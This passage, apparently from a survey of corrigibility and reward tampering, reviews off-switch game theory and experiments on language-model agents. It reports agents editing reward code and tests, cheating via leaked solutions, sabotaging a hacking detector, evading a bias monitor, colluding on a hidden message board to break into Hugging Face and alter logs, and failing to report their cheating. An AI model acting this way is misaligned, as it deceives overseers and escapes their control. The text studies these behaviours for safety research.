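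Suppose the assistant can word its question about the gym so that the user always says yes. An assistant that tries to maximize U would gain nothing from this, because the answer would no longer depend on what the user wanted. The slanted question would be worth 1.0, the same as acting at once, while a fair question is worth 1.8. But an assistant that gets 1 point for a yes and 0 for a no expects 1 from a slanted question and 0.6 from a fair one, so it has a reason to slant the question even though it asks before acting.

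The first assistant resembles an agent that learns the intended reward directly, while ordinary training on user ratings rewards behaviour like the second assistant's. The off-switch game assumes that the designer has already built an agent of the first kind.

An agent that maximises a single stream of reward is also hard to make correctable in general. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers worlds with an off action, after which the reward is always 0, and a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make such an agent meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in all of these worlds. Nayebi instead proposes giving the agent separate reward functions in order of priority, so that it considers the task only after satisfying the safety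 functions.

Caring about the user isn't enough either if the agent is sure it already knows what is good for them. Clark argues that such an agent could keep everyone well and still gain by making sure nobody ever used their power to override it. Making an override less likely doesn't have to harm anyone, so a goal that counts only people's welfare might not rule it out.

### A wrong model of the user

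The guarantee for a rational user assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly things can go if they aren't. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of games in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them. They are also called assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so it believes the risky action is worth 54, not −50, to the second group. This robot calculates that the risky action is better for everyone. It takes that action whatever the user says, because it can only learn from the user's instructions which kind of user it is serving.

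Therefore, 5 percent of the time, a faulty robot meets a user it can harm, for an average loss of 2.5 points. That is more than the working robots can earn, so people would do better without any of the robots. Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

The result improves if the designer hard-codes the robot to stop when told. The user can then order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the switch works, it does. Carey also tried compensating the robot for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it brought even a small benefit.

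A person needs an off switch most when the other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore argues that the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the program being correct.

Even without a programming error, the robot may become too confident. Suppose the gym assistant thinks there is a 99 percent chance that its user has given up on the gym, when the evidence supports only 60 percent. If it expects the user to answer wrongly 10 percent of the time, it will cancel the membership without asking. Canceling earns 1.0 on average, while asking would have earned 1.54.

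More learning doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Once an agent has learned everything it can about its user, it may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. It might be acceptable if the agent has learned correctly, but the agent could also be confidently wrong. In the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), one of the two authors imagines an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. If the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are too embarrassed to admit they like vanilla.

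### More rounds, and other ways to find out

The original game ends after one decision. Freedman and Gleave extended it to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the user tells it to switch off. In a single round it would obey, because switching off is worth 0, which is better than −1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next.

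Giving the user a third answer, "wait", could restore the robot's obedience. A user who wanted a different proposal would then choose "wait", so an instruction to switch off would mean that nothing the robot could do was worthwhile.

Longer games also involve longer plans, which people find harder to judge. If the user errs more often on longer plans, the robot has more reason to ignore the user's answer. Asking about small steps reduces errors but interrupts the user more often. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. They would prefer one that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as it judges its own uncertainty well and still stops when told to.

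The robot may also have ways to get the information without asking the user. Suppose the gym assistant's user answers wrongly 10 percent of the time and each interruption carries a penalty of 0.3, so asking is worth 1.24. The assistant could instead check the user's location history, which carries no penalty and gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. That is worth 1.67, so the assistant checks the history instead of asking.

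Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that the user's decision is the only source of information. With another source available, a robot might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The robot defers only because it needs information, but the user may want the final say for other reasons.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

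In the original game, the user knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code that may delete files its user no longer wants. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Neither knows both. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

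| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The average result over all four cases is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, which loses at most 1, and asking only about code for version 2.0. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though the assistant shares the user's goals and the user reasons perfectly.

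Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. So if the assistant could tell its user which code it had, it could always ask, and the average in this example would rise to 2.

Between these extremes, a better-informed user can get asked less often. In another version of the example, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code:

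| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

The assistant should always ask if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but it should run type A code without asking if the user can see the whole number. In the second case, the user doesn't know the type of code, so a user with version 1.0 would refuse type A code that works, and a user with version 1.1 would approve type A code that fails. Asking about type A code is therefore worth 1/3 on average, and running it without asking is worth 2/3.

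Letting the two sides exchange a few messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which an assistant that always asks will almost never ask if it is allowed one extra message. The user's average payoff never falls in these cases, provided both sides play as well as possible. But a payoff function may leave out something the user cares about, and then an assistant that skips the question to raise the payoff could do harm.

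An assistant with the right goal may also have reasons to control what its user sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and the assistant knows which ones will work on the user's computer. If it can't explain this, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If it can send messages that the user understands, without penalty, it no longer needs to remove them.

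Another reason to alter what the user sees is to learn what the user wants. Suppose the assistant will later have to choose between a computer with fast graphics chips and one with fast ordinary processors. Today the user is choosing between two machines with ordinary processors, so the assistant can't learn from that choice which kind they prefer. It therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which one the user picks. The incentive would disappear if the user could tell the assistant their preference, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make too many decisions to ask about each one.

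The assistant may also withhold detail to prevent the user from making mistakes. In one example, one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The user is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference seems small. With the manual, the user earns 3.86 points on average. With the summary, the user always expects a difference of 4 points and earns 3.93 on average, so the assistant shows them the summary.

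All three assistants want the best outcome for the user, so wanting accurate answers doesn't guarantee that an assistant will ask honest questions. The choice between the two machines is the clearest case, because the assistant shows the user something false to learn something true. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and still form accurate beliefs. Few users of a real assistant would know its policy that well.

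### Asking when messages have a cost

A signalling game is game theorists' standard model for situations in which one player knows something and sends a message about it to another. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses this model to include the stage at which the robot learns what the user likes.

The user first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot uses these to estimate how much the user would like any other recipe. It then proposes a new recipe and can cook it at once, ask the user first, or stay with the user's old favourite. An earlier reformulation, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also treated the user's preferences as hidden information. But Benavoli and colleagues object that its robot never learns those preferences, and that its irrational user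 deliberately picks the worst option.

Their results match those of the original game. Asking is always among the robot's best options when the user is rational, but if the user makes mistakes, the robot asks only if it is uncertain. The researchers also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the user's tastes never asked, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

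They then added a cost for each message. The user has already incurred the cost of the original set of choices by the time the robot decides what to do, so that cost is the same for all three options, and only the cost of the extra question affects the decision. A robot with no uncertainty now never asks, even if the user is perfectly rational, because asking has a cost and the robot would learn nothing from it. An uncertain robot asks if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of asking.

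Benavoli and colleagues conclude that users who value the off switch shouldn't penalise messages. This advice is easier to follow when somebody chose the penalty than when the messages take up the user's own time. Benavoli and colleagues also count any decision not to ask as disabling the off switch, which makes their result sound more alarming than it is. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot can act without asking and still stop when its user tells it to.

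In this model, the robot shares the user's goals, so the user has no reason to lie about their preferences, at least if their mistakes aren't random. In a related paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the user's message also includes whether they want the robot to shut down.

### Handing control to a mentor

All these agents need a reasonable estimate of what they might be getting wrong. Other designs make the agent pessimistic about anything new and have it hand control to a mentor when its prospects look poor. The mentor is a person or a trusted program that can choose actions for the agent.

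*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of how the world might work. It selects the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It calls on a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if its own best plan is worth nothing in the worst case.

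They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that it asks less and less often. By making the agent more pessimistic, the designer can also make the probability that it causes any given unprecedented event as small as they like, provided the agent's models are rich enough to detect the event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of one half. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

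### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce the same caution more simply. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. At step t, it works as follows:

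1. If a mentor's turn is still running, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent estimates the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from it. This probability is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.
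4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks towards zero.

Their safety theorem depends on how the agent treats events it has never seen. Its prior beliefs include every computable world. For any event E that a program can recognise, there is a world that fits all the agent's experience so far but gives a reward of −L forever once E happens. No evidence can rule out this world until E happens. If the agent gives it a probability of p, the agent's expected reward after E is at most

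(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 1 − (L + 1)p.

This is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 199, a 1 percent suspicion is enough to make the agent hand over control.

The probability p depends on how simple the event is, and roughly halves with each extra bit in the program needed to recognise it. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. The theorem states that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

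where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own choices never bring about E until a mentor's action has done so.

The event could be the assistant changing its own ratings file. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that an advanced agent would have reason to try this as an experiment. Suppose again that honest work brings 0.6 per step and a corrupted file would bring 1. With L at 199, the Golden Handcuffs agent prefers honest work if it sees more than a 0.2 percent chance that tampering would bring −L at every step from then on. It still maximises observed reward, and it avoids tampering only because an unprecedented action might lead to −L.

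This protection covers only events that are recognisable from the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards, which may not show that a user has slowly come to depend on addictive games. The event must also be new. If a mentor had often recommended games, another recommendation would not be unprecedented. Each repetition of an event weakens the guarantee, although a larger L protects against more repetitions.

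The required L can also be enormous. Even a 100-bit program, about the length of a 12-letter word, requires an L above 10^30, before counting the constant C. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on the expected number of times the agent hands over control for safety, but that limit is proportional to L. With an L this large, the agent could leave everything to its mentors for longer than anyone could use it and still stay within the limit.

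The theorem also assumes that the mentors never cause the event, even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent can't be built exactly as described, because no computer can calculate its beliefs. It is also as wary of harmless novelty as of harmful novelty, so it might never achieve something useful that its mentors couldn't.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent usually plans as if it will never hand over control, much as a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will never change. They expect this to be more robust than an ordinary off switch, because the agent's loss of confidence triggers the handover and nobody has to notice the problem first. But the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

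## What language-model agents have done

The formal results concern agents defined as maximising feedback. A language model's behaviour comes from training on text and then several further rounds of training, so only experiments can show whether it tampers with its reward. Most of these experiments report "reward hacking", which covers both tampering with the reward process and exploiting a weak test that works as written. A model may do either without having reward as its goal, perhaps because it is trying to finish the task and can't find an honest way.

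### From flattery to editing the reward code

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, ran an early experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward functions. They wanted to know whether a model that earns reward for small tricks will go on to larger ones. They started with a version of Anthropic's assistant Claude that had been through training for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and gave it a series of tasks:

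1. It earned more by agreeing with the user's politics.
2. It earned more by praising the user's work too highly.
3. It earned more by altering a checklist so that unfinished work counted as finished.
4. In the last task, which was only a test, it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. Nobody asked it to.

The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of these, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. The same model without training on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. Mixing ordinary harmlessness training into the curriculum made little difference.

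Changing the code was reward tampering in the strict sense, even though the code was a mock-up and the change earned the model nothing. In published transcripts, the model's private reasoning was about getting a higher reward, so it seems to have been pursuing reward in at least some of the 45 cases. But the researchers had designed the curriculum to bring this out, and the rate is weak evidence about models with ordinary training.

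### Permission to cheat during training

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or in documents they added to its earlier training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed these cheats.

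The model learned one cheat that exploited a weak check by ending the test program early with a signal that normally means success. It learned another that changed how the test results were reported. The second cheat was reward tampering, because the reported result no longer depended on what the tests had found.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

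The researchers then changed one line of the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that cheating goes with bad character in text written by people, so a model that cheats against instructions also learns the other traits of such a character, while a model that has permission to cheat does not.

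Permission to cheat changed what else the model learned from cheating, but it did not reduce the incentive, since cheating earned as much reward as before. So a designer who wants the task done still has to fix the tests.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described a model the size of Claude Opus that researchers had trained on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring.

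This is the clearest case of a language model that both tampers and pursues reward. The researchers describe it as seeking reward within the current episode, and found no evidence that it pursued reward beyond the episode or its own survival. Like the weekly assistant that counts only its next rating, such an agent has no reason to influence the user to give higher ratings later. But the model still took long sequences of harmful actions within one episode.

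Reward hacking can spread without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacking went on to hack even when doing so required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight. The models may have behaved differently because they suspected a test, which makes the result harder to interpret.

### Evidence that a model is after reward

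*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that forms beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and aims for a high score instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

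OpenAI notes in a post on the same study that a model may reason this way because it values the grader's approval for its own sake, or because it seeks approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The definition doesn't distinguish between these motives. The second is similar to that of the agent Quintin Pope described, which wants the reward button so that nobody else can use it to change its values.

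A model may also think about the grader only because the grader is its best clue to what the task is. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI model that concluded during training, "This hack can satisfy the test." The model was plainly exploiting a weak test, but the remark doesn't show whether it was seeking reward or just trying to finish. Better evidence would come from changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

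### MONA with language models

If training on later rewards teaches a model to cheat in several steps, a designer can leave those rewards out. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval.

Besides the camera gridworld, the MONA paper reports tests on two tasks of two steps each with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the second step's score.

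In the first task, the model turned a written programming problem into ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote a program, which was scored mainly by how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem.

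Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 1.0 at the first step, but the program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against easy ones. Ordinary learning favours easy tests because their total reward is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. MONA counts only the first step's reward when training the choice of tests, so the model has no incentive to change the kind of test it already writes.

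Over ten training runs for each method, the MONA models scored lower on their own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests. They had tried writing weak tests while exploring, but their training didn't reward it. The models' tests were part of the reward process for the second step, so weakening them comes close to reward tampering, although the designers had assigned the model to write them. The set-up was also artificial in that the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it explored.

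The second task was the loan application test, but this time the same model wrote the summary and made the decision. Nationality again predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The model given ordinary training performed better than is possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. In one pair of summaries, it treated the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

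Here the model got past a monitor without altering it, which is exploitation rather than tampering. The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still avoided mentioning it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

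An agent trained with MONA almost by definition earns somewhat less observed reward. In the programming task, the lost reward did not reflect better work, so losing it was an improvement. Performance does suffer when the overseer fails to recognise a good plan, as with AlphaGo's move. The model could still cheat within a single step by writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers.

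*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the gridworld experiment and confirmed the difference between MONA and ordinary learning for a standard neural-network method. It also added several kinds of approval learned from data, to begin measuring how MONA's protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes. The reproduction doesn't cover the two language-model tasks.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

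The simplest way for a user to refuse something is to forbid it in advance. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how well this works. To each of 89 programming and computing tasks, they added a folder that contained the solution and the tests, as if left there by mistake. A monitoring program recorded any access to the files, so nobody had to judge whether an agent had cheated.

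They ran five models on every task with the original instructions, and again with each of four warnings:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid information leaks" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
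| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For most models, a general warning not to cheat roughly halved the rate of cheating, and a precise warning nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the general warning than without it, and it still opened the folder in one run in six when told not to.

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a flaw could fix it. Even precise instructions leave room for interpretation. GLM-5.2 ran two scripts from the forbidden folder, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the scripts but not running them.

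The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, then told the user and offered to redo the work without them, which a user might not call cheating.

The agents read leaked answers but did not alter the scoring, so none of this was reward tampering. The experiment also does not distinguish an agent that wants a high score from one that wants the task done. Agents cheated more on harder tasks, which fits both explanations. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent gains more from corrupting a signal when honest work earns less reward.

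How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the test. On a benchmark where an agent can pass only by writing code that contradicts its instructions, four of these models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On another benchmark, the same four cheated at most 2 percent of the time.

Many benchmarks count tampering together with milder cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* groups skipping a verification step with altering the evaluation functions, and found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) counts tampering with the evaluator separately, which is more useful for judging the incentive to tamper.

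The UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises with clear rules. All five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked", and they often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring its actions.

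### When the record shows that a cheat passed

An agent can also come to treat cheating as permitted after seeing others get away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

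Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Telling agents in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases.

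Rejecting cheats only partly kept other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the code approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Nearly all the cheats they saw were marked as rejected, but the agents could still see a way to pass in the code. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no one warned them, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two.

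These agents exploited a weak test but didn't tamper with how it produced its result. They weren't being trained, so cheating earned them no reward, and in their written reasoning they often cited the earlier acceptance as justification. Permission led agents in Vaid's experiment to cheat when they mostly wouldn't have otherwise, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it limited what a cheating model went on to do elsewhere.

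### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

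About 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. According to their own reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Within hours they had found a general way to cheat, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they spent much of their later effort making it look legitimate.

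The agents also tried to change the records of what they had done. They altered some logs, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the logs that the transcripts came from. Their target was the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

These agents attempted reward tampering, though nobody had trained them for the purpose of studying it. It is less clear whether each agent was pursuing its own reward. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. The agents may instead have shared the goal of beating the exercise.

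The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said agents had been using such message boards in training since May. If cheating succeeded during training, the training may have strengthened it, whatever the agents' original motive.

Other incidents involved unauthorised access without clear evidence of tampering. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations, but the search missed the fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment, which gave the models internet access. It also mentions a separate case at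 the UK institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

Cheating had become common enough by mid-2026 to distort measurements of ability. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

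In December 2026, news outlets reported much lower cheating rates for the newest models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The scores for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

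| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Because the scores also count cases like this, which aren't reward tampering, they don't measure how often each model tampers. But some of the most capable models have the best scores, so cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model.

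In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

Low scores could also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

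Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, and peralice suspects that it exploits such flaws about as often as Opus 5.5 does. These results come from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a low rate of cheating on recognisable tests may not carry over to a user's own work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model can still suspect that it is being tested.

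### How people answer permission prompts

Asking for human approval before acting is already widely used. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. These prompts control what the agent does and aren't feedback for training it, so they test the user's attention more than the agent's incentives.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and that users approve 97 percent of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. For better evidence, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent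 early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

In the gym membership example, asking a perfectly attentive user is worth 0.8 more than cancelling at once, because the user stops every bad cancellation. If users approve every good cancellation but stop only 13.6 percent of the bad ones, asking is worth 0.11 more. If they stop only 5 percent, it is worth 0.04 more, and even a minor interruption would outweigh that gain.

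Many users avoid being asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a whole class of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

Users reject larger proposals more often. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39 percent of the time. This is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues expected, which was that people would find larger actions easier to judge. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another, so the figure doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous plans.

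In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocks risky commands and lets the rest through. The check stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 2.4 percent with the automated check contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 percent with manual approval. Users chose which mode to use, so some of that gap may come from differences in their work. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to support a change to its own product.

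The check is also a model, and an agent might learn to get past it. Apollo Research tested the check with artificial attacks, and after improvements it still missed 7 percent of them.

Most evidence on whether agents accept a refusal comes from cases where the action was prohibited in advance, as in the experiments of Roth and colleagues. Anthropic says that when the automated check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. After the check blocked this, Claude did not try to get around it. Anthropic does not report how often agents work around a block or a user's refusal.
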